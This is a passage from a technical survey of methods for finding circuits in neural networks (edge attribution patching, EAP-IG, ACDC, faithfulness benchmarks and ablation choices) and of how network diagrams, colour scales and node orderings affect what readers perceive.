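Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces these thousands of runs with an estimate based on slopes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to every edge of a model and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge into node v, with z_v as the total that enters v, the formula is

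EAP score = (e − e′) · ∂f/∂z_v

In a language model, e and the slope are lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The calculation has four steps:

1. A forward pass runs the model on the clean input and stores what every edge delivers.
2. Another forward pass does the same for the corrupted input. With an all-zero baseline, the example network doesn't need this pass, because every e′ is known to be zero.
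3. A backward pass starts at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer, as in training. It finds the slope of the output with respect to the total entering each node.
4. For each edge, the program multiplies the difference between the two stored amounts by the slope at the node where the edge ends.

One backward pass is enough because a node adds up the values its incoming edges deliver. A small increase from any edge raises the total by the same amount, so all the edges into a node share one slope. In the example at (1, 1, 1), the slopes are 1 at h1 and −1 at h2. The edges from x1 and x2 into h1 deliver 2 and 1, so they score 2 and 1. The edges from x2 and x3 into h2 deliver 1 each, so they score −1 each. These scores match those from activation patching, but they take one forward and one backward pass instead of a separate run for every edge.

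The estimates are exact here because both hidden units stay active or only just reach zero when an edge changes, but they can be far off in real models. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with the true patching scores in a small model that completes documentation for Python code. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true scores and tended to be about twice as large.

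A zero slope causes a particular problem. At (1, 1, −2), h2 is inactive, so EAP gives the edge from x3 to h2 a score of 0 whatever the corrupted input is. If the corrupted input is (1, 1, 1), activation patching gives the edge a score of 2, because h2 would rise to 2 and y would fall from 3 to 1. Hanna and colleagues therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the slope over K points between the corrupted input x′ and the clean input x:

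EAP-IG score = (e − e′) · (1/K) · Σ_k ∂f/∂z_v, taken at x′ + (k/K)·(x − x′)

where k runs from 1 to K. They use five points. For the edge from x3 to h2, the slope is −1 at three of the five points and 0 at the other two, an average of −0.6. The edge delivers −2 for the clean input and 1 for the corrupted one, so its score is (−3)·(−0.6) = 1.8, close to the true 2. With (0, 0, 0) as the corrupted input, however, h2 stays inactive at all five points and the score is still 0, although patching gives 1. EAP-IG reduces the problem but does not remove it.

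### Testing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which finds a circuit without using slopes. A circuit here is a small set of edges that is enough to perform one task. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. At each node, it replaces the value of one incoming edge with its corrupted value and measures how far the model's predictions move from those of the full model. If this distance grows by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays corrupted as the algorithm moves on to the next one.

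EAP scores every edge in the intact network, whereas ACDC tests each edge with the previously rejected edges already removed. ACDC can therefore account for some joint effects, but its result can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose ACDC runs on the example at (1, 1, 1) with a threshold slightly above 1, measures distance by the change in y, and tests the edge from x2 to h1 before the edges into h2. Removing that edge lowers y from 1 to 0, which is within the threshold, so the edge is left out. Removing the edge from x2 to h2 then brings y back to 1, so ACDC leaves that edge out too. The circuit no longer contains x2, even though both of its edges affect the output.

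In GPT-2 small, ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 edges for a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But ACDC tends to miss components that make the right answer less likely, and Conmy and colleagues found that its results are sensitive to the threshold and measure used.

### How do the methods compare?

To compare circuits, researchers usually keep the selected edges, ablate everything else and check how much of the model's behaviour remains. They call this faithfulness:

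faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m measures performance on the task, often as the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers, and "empty" means that every edge is ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit performs like the full model. The value can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out edges that lower the output. For the example at (1, 1, 1), a circuit with only the path from x1 through h1 to y outputs 2, while the full network outputs 1. With an all-zero baseline, the circuit's faithfulness is therefore 2.

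Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six. The difference was large for choosing between "is" and "are", where EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because they missed a crucial edge from the input to the first MLP layer. Neither EAP nor EAP-IG did well on indirect object identification, in which the model is told that Mary and John went shopping and should continue "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Their circuits reached a faithfulness of about 0.6, whereas activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

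Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, extended such comparisons to four models and four tasks. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that the result doesn't depend on one threshold. One of its two summary scores, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other, the circuit-model distance, measures how far faithfulness is from 1 on average, so it also penalises circuits that do better than the model. This selection of results shows the distance, for which lower is better:

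| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
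| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG did best on average, but it clearly beat EAP in only one of these four columns. Scores for whole components did much worse, partly because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing edges towards size when the component is kept.

The poor results of activation patching on Qwen are more surprising, because EAP and EAP-IG are only estimates of it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. They also point out that it measures each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when thousands of edges are removed together. For example, if two edges do the same job, each can seem unimportant because the other still works when it is removed. In a model that they had trained to contain a known circuit, activation patching was worse than random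 scores at identifying the circuit's edges. It scored 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random scores and 0.73 for EAP, where 1 is perfect.

Later work on the benchmark has tried other ways to improve results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition in which methods that combined several sets of scores or filtered out components with unstable contributions did particularly well. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces integrated gradients with RelP, which changes how the backward pass treats some of the model's calculations, and finds that RelP works well for edges between components.

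### The effect of the ablation on the result

The benchmark evaluates every circuit with values from corrupted inputs, which favours methods that also use those values to find the circuit. In the table, switching EAP to mean ablation raises its distance on GPT-2 small from 0.03 to 0.29. Mueller and colleagues expected such a difference, but it means the scores depend on both how well a method finds important edges and how well it suits a particular test.

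Miller and colleagues studied this dependence by re-testing published circuits. They list six choices behind every ablation, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, which replacement value to use, and whether to treat each word position separately. The best-known circuit, for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, recovered 87% of the model's performance in its original test, which ablated nodes even though the circuit's discoverers had defined it as a set of edges. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median rose well above 100%. Using resampled replacement values gave lower results than using means. Results also varied widely between sentences, so the average can be near 100% even when the circuit behaves quite unlike the model on many of them.

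The choice of ablation changes which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose workings are known because a program generated its weights. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an x. One of its edges carries only the position. Positions are the same in every text, so resampling doesn't change what the edge carries, and the edge seems unnecessary. Setting the edge to zero removes the position, and the edge becomes essential. Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit but searched with resampled values, so ACDC and two other algorithms appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used resampled values both to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

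Miller and colleagues show that changing the ablation changes scores and correct circuits. Later papers cite them for the stronger claim that it can reverse the ranking of methods, but a clear reversal appears in the earlier results of Conmy and colleagues. They compared ACDC with an older method that scores components by activation times gradient, using the hand-found circuit for indirect objects as the reference. When the ablation used corrupted values, ACDC identified the circuit's edges better, scoring 0.87 against the older method's 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When it used zeros, ACDC fell to 0.54 and the older method stayed at 0.79.

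Miller and colleagues recommend choosing an ablation that fits the question and reporting exactly what was done. For example, a researcher should ablate with zeros to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, but means are more suitable for studying only the choice between names. They also advise testing a circuit of edges by ablating edges.

CircuitKIT, the software presented in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), runs six checks on a circuit and reports the results side by side. Two measure faithfulness: one replaces everything outside the circuit with values from corrupted inputs, and the other removes it completely. The other four test whether different samples of the data produce the same circuit, whether the circuit still works when the wording changes, whether it performs better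 than random circuits of equal size, and whether it carries over to a related task. An optional seventh check measures how reliably changes to the model based on the circuit have the intended effect.

They compared six methods on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, scoring whole components. Besides EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC, they included EAP-GP, which averages slopes along a curved path, IBCircuit, which learns what to keep by training, and CD-T, which splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part:

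| Method | Faithfulness, corrupted values | Faithfulness, zeros | Share of the 15 known heads found | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% | 140 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% | 25 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% | 63 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% | 3,322 |

CD-T moves from fourth place to first when zeros replace the corrupted values, and EAP-GP drops from a tie for first to fifth. CD-T also finds none of the attention heads that earlier researchers had identified, so a circuit can pass both tests of faithfulness without including any of those heads. The comparison puts ACDC at a disadvantage because its circuit had to have a fixed number of components, whereas the method normally determines how many edges to keep. The test was also easier in one respect, because every circuit kept 70% of the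 components, whereas Hanna and colleagues aimed for 1–2% of the edges.

A circuit's faithfulness can even change sign depending on whether the components outside it are given corrupted values or zeros. Seth and colleagues looked for the components that make a small chat model refuse harmful requests. With corrupted values, the circuit they found recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. With zeros, its faithfulness was −2.61, meaning that it leaned further towards complying with harmful requests than the full model does with harmless ones.

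A high score also does not guarantee that the ranking of components is useful for other purposes. Seth and colleagues removed the 30% of a model's components that each method ranked lowest, and found that methods with more faithful circuits tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.78 across ten methods). They tested only one model on one task, and they recommend measuring the effect of such changes directly.

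## How do line width, colour and size show importance?

Diagrams show a score through a visible property of a line, a node or a table cell, usually its width, length, area or colour. People read some of these properties more accurately than others. The same scores can also look quite different under two reasonable scales.

### Displays of the weights

One of the earliest displays is the Hinton diagram, named after Geoffrey Hinton. It shows each weight as a square rather than a line. Positive weights are white and negative weights are black, on a grey background, and each square's area is proportional to the weight's size. Some versions have one panel per unit, with the weights from the inputs in the bottom row and the weights to later layers above them. In the example network, the bottom row for h1 would have two white squares and a gap for the zero weight from x3. The square for x1 would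 have twice the area of the one for x2, so its sides would be 1.41 times as long. The panel for h2 would have two equal white squares in the bottom row and a black one above.

*Preliminary Research*, a survey of early network displays, criticises Hinton diagrams for leaving out the connections. A reader can often see what one unit does, but not how the units work together.

The bond diagram keeps the layout of the network. Wejchert and Tesauro (1989), in *Neural Network Visualization*, drew each unit as a circle with an area proportional to its threshold, or bias. A triangle points from the unit towards each unit it connects to, and its length shows the size of the weight. Red triangles show positive weights and blue ones show negative weights. For the example network, the triangle from x1 to h1 would be twice as long as the others, and the circles would have zero area because every bias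 is zero.

Wejchert and Tesauro watched these diagrams change while small networks learned. One network learned the majority function, which outputs 1 only if more than half of the inputs are on. Its triangles grew from small random lengths until they were all positive and nearly equal, and the output unit had a large circle. This solution makes sense because every input counts equally and the large threshold keeps the output off until enough inputs are on.

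Another network, with six inputs and two hidden units, learned to recognise symmetrical patterns. The outermost pair of inputs had the longest triangles. Weights like these can detect symmetry if the two weights in each pair are equal in size and opposite in sign, because equal inputs then cancel out. Using a different size for each pair prevents a mismatch in one pair from cancelling a mismatch in another. The order of the pairs by weight size depended on the random starting weights.

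The animations also showed that the signs of the weights into the hidden units settled early and their sizes later. In runs that failed, one hidden unit usually had the wrong signs, which training could not correct and a display of sizes alone would not have shown.

The neural interpretation diagram uses lines of varying width instead of triangles. Holten (2011) says width is the common way to show an edge's weight, and reports that arrowheads show direction poorly in all but very simple graphs because they overlap. Neural interpretation diagrams don't need arrowheads, because their layers run in a fixed order from input to output.

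Beck's *Package 'NeuralNetTools'* documents the defaults of an R package that produces many of these diagrams. Positive weights are black and negative ones grey. All nodes are light blue and the same size, with labels such as I1, H1 and O1. Biases appear as extra nodes with their own lines. Pruned connections are hidden unless the user chooses a colour for them, in which case they appear as dashed lines.

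By default, the package rescales line widths to a range from 1 to 7. The manual describes the widths as proportional to the weights, but widths in a range that starts at 1 generally can't be. In one of the manual's examples, eight of the nine weights are between 0.11 and 1.49 in size, and the ninth, a bias, is 13.12. A linear rescaling of all nine gives the bias a width of 7 and the next largest weight a width of only 1.6. The weight of 1.49 is about nine times as large as the weight of 0.16, but its line is only 1.6 times as thick.

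### Displays of input scores

When only the input features have scores, a bar chart is usually enough. Each input gets a bar that starts at zero and extends right for a positive score or left for a negative one. For the input (1, 1, 1), the gradient times input scores would give x1 a bar of length 2 to the right, x2 no visible bar, and x3 a bar of length 1 to the left.

Images and texts have too many inputs for a bar chart, but their inputs already have positions. A heatmap therefore colours each pixel by its score, usually in a partly transparent layer over the image. For a text, the score sets the background colour of each word. Long words get a larger coloured area than short ones with the same score, which may make them look more important.

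The colour of the nodes in a network diagram can also show scores. Beck's manual includes code that colours the input nodes from light to dark green by their rank under Garson's algorithm. In the example network, x2 would be darkest and x3 lightest. Because the code uses ranks, the colours would be the same if the percentages were 34, 33.5 and 32.5 instead of 41.7, 33.3 and 25.

All these displays treat inputs one at a time. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, added the interactions between them. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The measure they use is

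H_jk = √( (1/n) · Σ [f_jk − f_j − f_k]² )

where the sum runs over the n rows of a dataset. Here f_j is the model's average prediction for a given value of input j, f_k is the same for input k, and f_jk is the average prediction for given values of both. Each is shifted so that its mean is zero. If the two effects simply add up, H is zero.

Their heatmap has a row and a column for every input. Green cells on the diagonal show each input's importance, and purple cells elsewhere show interactions between pairs of inputs. Deeper colours mean higher values. Their network plot shows the same information with a node for each input. More important inputs have larger, deeper green nodes, and the width and colour of the line between two nodes show how strongly those inputs interact.

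Each line joins two inputs and does not represent a connection in the neural network. Hidden units do not appear. In the example network, adding the cases (1, 3, 1) and (1, 3, −2) to the two used so far, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −2), gives the inputs x2 and x3 an H of 0.25, so they get a line. They interact because both feed into h2, which is active in some cases and not in others. No dataset would produce a line between x1 and x3, because no hidden unit receives both.

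In a model of cervical cancer risk, Inglis and colleagues found two inputs with low importance scores but a high H, which measures how strongly inputs interact. The inputs were the number of sexually transmitted diseases a patient had had and the number of sexual partners. A reader with only a bar chart of importance scores would have had reason to drop both. But H can be too high when inputs are correlated, and a plot of the model's predictions for this pair showed no sign of an interaction. A thick line between two inputs is therefore a reason to check the model's predictions before concluding that they interact.

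### Choosing the scales

Scores that cannot be negative, such as Garson's percentages, suit a colour scale that gets steadily darker. Signed scores need a scale that runs between two colours, with a neutral colour at zero and both ends equally far from zero. Suppose the scores run from −2 to 3 and a program stretches a blue-white-orange scale over that range. White then falls at 0.5, and a score of zero looks slightly blue. A scale from −3 to 3 puts white at zero.

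A sign is better left out when it has no stable meaning. If the activation function is symmetrical about zero, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a hidden unit leaves the network's output unchanged. *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* reports only the absolute values of its hidden-node scores because their signs differed at random between retrained copies of a network. Ablation scores do not have this problem because they measure the effect on the output.

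Colour can also show activity instead of weights. In *NeuroVis* (Srisuchinnawong, Homchanthanakul and Manoonpong, 2021), a tool for watching the networks that control robots, the width of a line shows the size of the weight, and its colour shows the weight times the current activation:

colour = clip(−1, γ · activation · weight, 1)

The result is coloured on a scale from red at −1 through grey at 0 to green at 1. The constant γ sets how quickly the colour saturates, and values below −1 or above 1 get the same red or green as the limits. At (1, 1, −2), the line from x3 to h2 would be red even though its weight is positive, because x3 is negative. The line from h2 to y would be grey because h2 is inactive. Readers can see whether a line raises or lowers the next unit without having to combine two signs themselves.

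Red and green are a poor choice for showing a weight's sign, because roughly 8% of men of European descent have trouble telling them apart. Blue and orange are safer, and so is adding a second cue, such as a line pattern. Wejchert and Tesauro marked negative weights with diagonal stripes when they had to print in shades of grey. *Speech as an indicator for psychosocial stress*, which draws networks of statistical associations, uses dashed red lines for negative links and solid blue lines for positive ones. Black lines for positive weights and grey for negative ones also stay distinct when printed without colour, but grey stands out less on white paper, so negative weights can look less important than positive ones of the same size.

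The range of the scale is a separate decision. The next table gives line widths for the example network, with 6 points for the thickest line. The last column uses the patching scores at (1, 1, 1), with all-zero inputs for comparison:

| Edge | Weight | Width by weight, one scale for the network | Width by weight, one scale per layer | Width by patching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
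| x2 to h1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| x2 to h2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 (negative) |
| x3 to h2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 (negative) |
| h1 to y | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| h2 to y | −1 | 3 (negative) | 6 (negative) | 4 (negative) |

With one scale for the whole network, the thickest line is the orange one from x1 to h1. The other lines are half as thick, and only the one from h2 to y is blue. With a separate scale for each layer, the two lines into y become as thick as the line from x1, and the right-hand side stands out most. Neither version is more correct, since weights in different layers multiply different quantities. The patching scores, however, are all changes in y, so a single scale suits them. In this example, the widths of the lines entering h1 and h2 add up to the widths of the lines leaving them.

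Which lines a cut-off removes depends on the scale. Removing every line below 60% of the maximum width leaves only the line from x1 to h1 in the first drawing, so there is no path to the output. The second drawing keeps three lines, including one from h2 to y, but none that lead into h2. Inglis and colleagues set the cut-off for their cancer model at an H of 0.08 after looking at a histogram of all the values. A histogram can show a gap between strong and weak scores, but choosing the cut-off is still a judgement, so the caption should state it.

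Pictures of two models need a shared scale if readers are to compare them. Inglis and colleagues compared two models of enrolment at American colleges. The number of full-time undergraduates was the most important input in both, but its score was 0.6 in one model and 0.16 in the other. On separate scales, its cell would have been the darkest green in both pictures. A shared scale only helps if the scores have the same units. Beck's manual warns against comparing sums of connection weights between models at all.

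### How accurately do people read these properties?

Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, ranked visual properties by how accurately people can read numbers from them. Position along a common scale came first, followed by position on separate scales, then length and angle, then area, with shading and colour saturation last. They left out hue because colours such as red and green have no natural order from small to large.

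They tested only part of this ranking. In one experiment, 55 people looked at bar charts and estimated what percentage one marked value was of another. The average error was 1.4 to 2.5 times as large for lengths as for positions. In another, with 54 people, the error for angles in pie charts was about twice that for positions in bar charts. They ranked area and colour using earlier research and theory. Their later study, *An experiment in graphical perception*, tested area and found it the least accurate of six kinds of judgement. The distance between the objects being compared also affected accuracy, which matters for lines at opposite ends of a network.

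Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the comparison of position and length online, with 50 people per chart, and again found that people judged position more accurately. They also tested circles and rectangles, whose areas people judged about equally badly. Among the rectangles, the largest errors came from pairs of squares, the shape used in Hinton diagrams. People may compare the sides instead of the areas, which is most misleading when both shapes are squares.

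Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, removed the axes and gridlines. They showed 105 people one shape at a time and asked for its value as a percentage of the maximum. They also flashed 20 shapes on the screen for a tenth of a second and asked whether one was different. The typical errors below leave out a constant that their analysis adds to every error:

| Property | Typical error, percentage points | Odd one out detected |
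|---|---|---|
| Position on a line | 9 | 89% |
| Length | 11 | 80% |
| Colour saturation | 15 | 79% |
| Area | 19 | 92% |
| Lightness | 21 | 77% |

Area was among the worst properties for reading a value and the best for finding an outlier. Large nodes therefore work well for drawing attention to important units, but a bar chart or a printed number is better for showing how important they are. Outliers are probably harder to detect in network diagrams than in these tests, where the other shapes were all identical and people knew which property to watch.

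On average, people judged a square with half the maximum area to be about 75% as large as the biggest one. If people read Hinton diagrams the same way, the weight of 1 from x2 would look like 1.5 next to the weight of 2 from x1. Lee and colleagues also found that varying a shape's lightness raised the typical error in judging its saturation from 15 to 22 points. Heatmaps over photographs may have the same problem, because the image underneath is light in some places and dark in others.

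None of these experiments used lines in a network, but Guo, Huang and Laidlaw (2015) did in *Representing Uncertainty in Graph Edges*. They showed 20 students graphs with 18 nodes and 25 edges. Width, hue or saturation showed each edge's strength at one of five levels, and a second property, such as lightness or transparency, showed how certain it was. In one task, the students had five seconds to decide whether a graph contained an edge of a given strength. In the other, they had three seconds to decide which of two graphs was stronger overall.

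Width was the best of the three for finding a single edge, 8.8 percentage points ahead of saturation. It was the worst for judging a whole graph, 6 points behind hue. So thick lines in a neural interpretation diagram are easy to find, but a reader may misjudge whether a network has mostly strong or mostly weak connections. The experiment used only hues from green to blue, to give them a natural order, and the result may not apply to other colour scales.

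Adding a second property often made the first harder to read. When lightness showed certainty and the levels were easy to tell apart, students judged strength 18.3 points more accurately from width than from hue. Transparency also made hues harder to read, so a faded line can lose the colour that shows its sign. Using width for size and hue for sign therefore seems safer than fading the weak lines. In a pilot test, people took two to three times as long to find a line of medium strength as one of the strongest or weakest. Readers can probably find the dominant connections in a diagram much faster than they can rank the rest.

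### When is a table easier to read?

A network can also be drawn as a matrix, a table with a row and a column for every node and a mark in each cell where two nodes are connected. No lines cross in a table, however many weights there are. A layered network needs only one smaller table per pair of layers. Colouring the cells of the example network's weight table would give the row for h1 a dark orange cell, a light orange cell and a white one, and the row for h2 a white cell and two light orange ones.

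*A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004) compared how well people read node-link diagrams and matrices of random graphs with 20, 50 and 100 nodes at three densities. People did seven tasks, such as finding the node with the most connections or a neighbour that two nodes share. According to Fekete's later summary (2014), node-link diagrams were better for sparse graphs of 20 nodes, while matrices were easier to read for dense graphs and those with more than 20 nodes in every task except finding a path.

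A small neural network with ten inputs, nine hidden units and one output already has 20 nodes, and 99 lines if every layer is fully connected. The limit of 20 is only a rough guide, though, because the test graphs had no layers, which make a drawing more orderly, and no weights, which would let a designer make most of the lines thin.

The exception for paths matters more here than for most graphs, because a main reason for drawing a network is to follow an input through the hidden units to the output. To follow x2 in the tables, a reader has to find its column, note the coloured cells for h1 and h2, then look up both units in the second table. In the node-link diagram, the two paths are visible at once. Inglis and colleagues similarly noticed that linking two inputs to a strong interaction took considerable effort in their heatmap but was immediate in their network plot.

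In *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations*, Abdelaal, Angerbauer and colleagues (2022) tested a third design, the bipartite layout, with 150 people online. This layout puts the nodes in two parallel rows and draws the connections between them, like two neighbouring layers of a neural network. It helped people see the overall structure of large networks, but matrices were the most reliable across the tasks. For a network with dozens of units, a coloured matrix is therefore better for showing the full set of weights, and a node-link diagram can show the few strongest paths.

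## In what order should inputs and hidden units be placed?

The hidden units in a layer have no natural order. Swapping h1 and h2 in the example network, together with their weights, changes the drawing but not the function. Lasfar and Tóth (2023), in *Patch seriation to visualize data and model parameters*, call the order of neurons "usually totally arbitrary". Most software draws the hidden units in the order of the weight table, which results from the random starting weights. Inputs usually appear in the order of the columns in the data file. Some inputs, such as wavelengths or months, have a natural order that is often worth keeping.

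Readers may still assume that a unit's position means something. McGrath and colleagues (1997), in *The Effect of Spatial Arrangement on Judgments and Errors in Interpreting Graphs*, showed 80 graduate students three of five arrangements of the same social network. They conclude that the arrangement can influence which people seem prominent, who seems to connect different groups, and which groups readers see. The network had no layers, but a hidden unit at the top of its column could plausibly look more important than one at the bottom.

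Someone drawing a network therefore has to choose an order. The main options are to sort the nodes by importance, to avoid crossing lines, or to put similar nodes next to each other.

### Sorting by importance

In *Learning from methylomes*, Champigny, Unda and colleagues (2019) sorted their inputs by importance. They trained networks to tell balsam poplar leaves from wood using methylation, a chemical marking, at particular DNA sites. They started with 8,400 sites and trained smaller and smaller networks, each time dropping the sites with the lowest importance scores. The network they drew used 14 sites and classified all 33 test samples correctly. With 14 randomly chosen sites, the best network got ten of the 33 wrong.

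Because the network had two hidden layers, they used a score that Gedeon designed for this case. An R script sorted the scores, weights and biases, and the NeuralNetTools package then drew the neural interpretation diagram. The input nodes ranged from bright green for the highest score to dark green for the lowest, so readers could see what the order meant.

The weights have to move with the nodes. Moving an input means moving its column in the weight table, and moving a hidden unit means moving its row, bias and outgoing weight. If a program sorted only the labels, the lines would start from the wrong inputs.

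A sorted column makes the most important inputs easy to find, but the order depends on the score. It can also make lines cross, which happens when one line starts above another and ends below it. For the example network, the results are:

| Inputs sorted by | Order from top to bottom | Crossings with h1 above h2 | Crossings with h2 above h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 3 |
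| Garson's percentage | x2, x1, x3 | 1 | 2 |
| Size of the connection weight sum | x1, x3, x2 | 1 | 2 |

Ranking the inputs by Garson's algorithm puts x2 at the top, and ranking them by the size of their connection weight sums, ignoring sign, puts it at the bottom. Both orders force at least one crossing, because x2 is the only input with lines to both hidden units. The drawing is clearest when x2 sits between the other two inputs. Sorting by the signed sums (2, 0 and −1) happens to keep the original order and avoids the crossing.

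### Reducing the number of crossings

The standard method for layered drawings comes from Sugiyama and colleagues. As Giannopoulos, Goetze and colleagues (2025) describe in *One-Sided Local Crossing Minimization*, it orders the first two layers, then keeps the second fixed while it orders the third, and so on. It sweeps forwards and backwards until the number of crossings stops falling or it reaches a set limit.

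A simple way to order one layer is the barycentre rule. Boehmer, George and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee*, a paper on a program that minimises crossings, define it as placing each node at the average position of its neighbours in the fixed layer:

barycentre of h = (sum of the positions of h's neighbours) / (number of neighbours)

The program then sorts the nodes by these averages. Starting from Garson's order of x2, x1, x3, it works like this:

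1. The inputs stay fixed at positions 1, 2 and 3. h1 has lines from x2 and x1, so its average is 1.5. h2 has lines from x2 and x3, so its average is 2. h1 goes on top, which leaves one crossing.
2. Now h1 and h2 stay fixed at positions 1 and 2. The averages are 1 for x1, 1.5 for x2 and 2 for x3. The inputs move into the order x1, x2, x3, and the crossing disappears.
3. Another sweep changes nothing, so the program stops.

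The median rule uses the middle neighbour instead of the average. Eades and Wormald proved that, with suitable tie-breaking, it never gives more than three times the minimum number of crossings for a layer. The barycentre rule has no such guarantee, but Giannopoulos and colleagues describe it as highly effective in practice.

Finding the true minimum is much harder. Trying every order soon becomes impossible, since 20 hidden units have about 2.4 quintillion orders. A program can easily work out which of two units should go above the other, but these pairwise choices can form a cycle. Suppose there are nine inputs and three hidden units. Unit A has lines from inputs 2, 4 and 9, unit B from 1, 6 and 8, and unit C from 3, 5 and 7. The lines of A and B cross four times if B is above A, and five times if A is above B. Likewise, C should be above B, and A above C. No order can meet all three conditions,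 so the minimum is 13 crossings instead of 12. The barycentre rule doesn't help here, because the average input position is 5 for all three units.

In a larger layer, many such circles overlap, and the program has to find the set of preferences it can give up with the smallest total penalty. This problem is NP-hard even when one of the two layers is fixed, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of nodes.

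This is rarely an obstacle for networks small enough to draw in full. *Drawing Binary Tanglegrams* (2008) cites experiments by Jünger and Mutzel, who could quickly compute the exact minimum number of crossings for a layer of up to 60 nodes when the other layer was fixed. When both layers were free and had more than 15 nodes each, they recommended repeated barycentre sweeps.

Full connection is a bigger problem. If every input has a line to every hidden unit, any two inputs and any two hidden units produce exactly one crossing, whatever the order. With m inputs and n hidden units, the total is always

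m(m − 1)/2 · n(n − 1)/2

A fully connected network with ten inputs and nine hidden units has 1,620 crossings between these two layers, in any order. Trained networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, so minimising crossings normally makes sense only after pruning, and the best order then depends on the pruning cut-off. One could also weight each neighbour's position by the size of the connecting weight, which tends to keep the thick lines from crossing even when the total number of crossings stays the same.

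Other methods change how the nodes or lines are drawn. In *Confluent Layered Drawings*, Eppstein and colleagues replace the lines between fully connected groups of nodes with branching, tree-like curves. This would suit a plain architecture diagram, but merged lines can't each show their own weight. *Splitting Vertices in 2-Layer Graph Drawings* (2023) presents methods that draw some nodes more than once. In the example, one copy of x2 could have the line to h1 and another the line to h2. But a reader who overlooked one copy would miss that x2 has two opposing effects.

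### Do crossings make a diagram harder to read?

The best-known evidence comes from Purchase's *Which Aesthetic Has the Greatest Effect on Human Understanding?* (1997). She asked 55 computer science students about ten drawings of the same graph, which had 16 nodes and 28 edges. For each drawing, they had to give the length of the shortest path between two nodes, the smallest number of nodes whose removal would separate two nodes, and the smallest number of edges whose removal would do the same.

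The drawings varied five properties, one at a time. The students answered three questions about each drawing. Crossings had by far the largest effect. The students made an average of 0.29 errors on the drawing with few crossings and 0.80 on the one with many, and their average time more than doubled. Bends in the lines increased the average number of errors from 0.24 to 0.53. Neither the angles between lines leaving a node nor aligning the drawing to a grid had a significant effect.

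Only one drawing represented each condition, so some of the difference may be due to other peculiarities of those two drawings. The effect of crossings also seems to depend on the size of the graph. Kobourov, Pupyrev and Saket (2014), in *Are Crossings Important for Drawing Large Graphs?*, generated 10,000 layouts of each of their graphs. They then compared the layout with the fewest crossings with one that had about twice as many. Sixteen people did four tasks on each:

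| Graphs | Time, fewest crossings | Time, twice as many | Accuracy, fewest crossings | Accuracy, twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nodes | 48.8 s | 56.6 s | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| 120 nodes | 58.0 s | 62.2 s | 86.3% | 83.1% |

The differences were statistically significant only for the small graphs. With so few participants, this doesn't show that crossings are harmless in large ones. In the denser graphs with 120 nodes, accuracy fell significantly, from 83.5% to 77.3%. In the large graphs, extra crossings made people worse at finding the length of a shortest path but better at naming the neighbours that two nodes share. Kobourov and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention when a drawing looks difficult.

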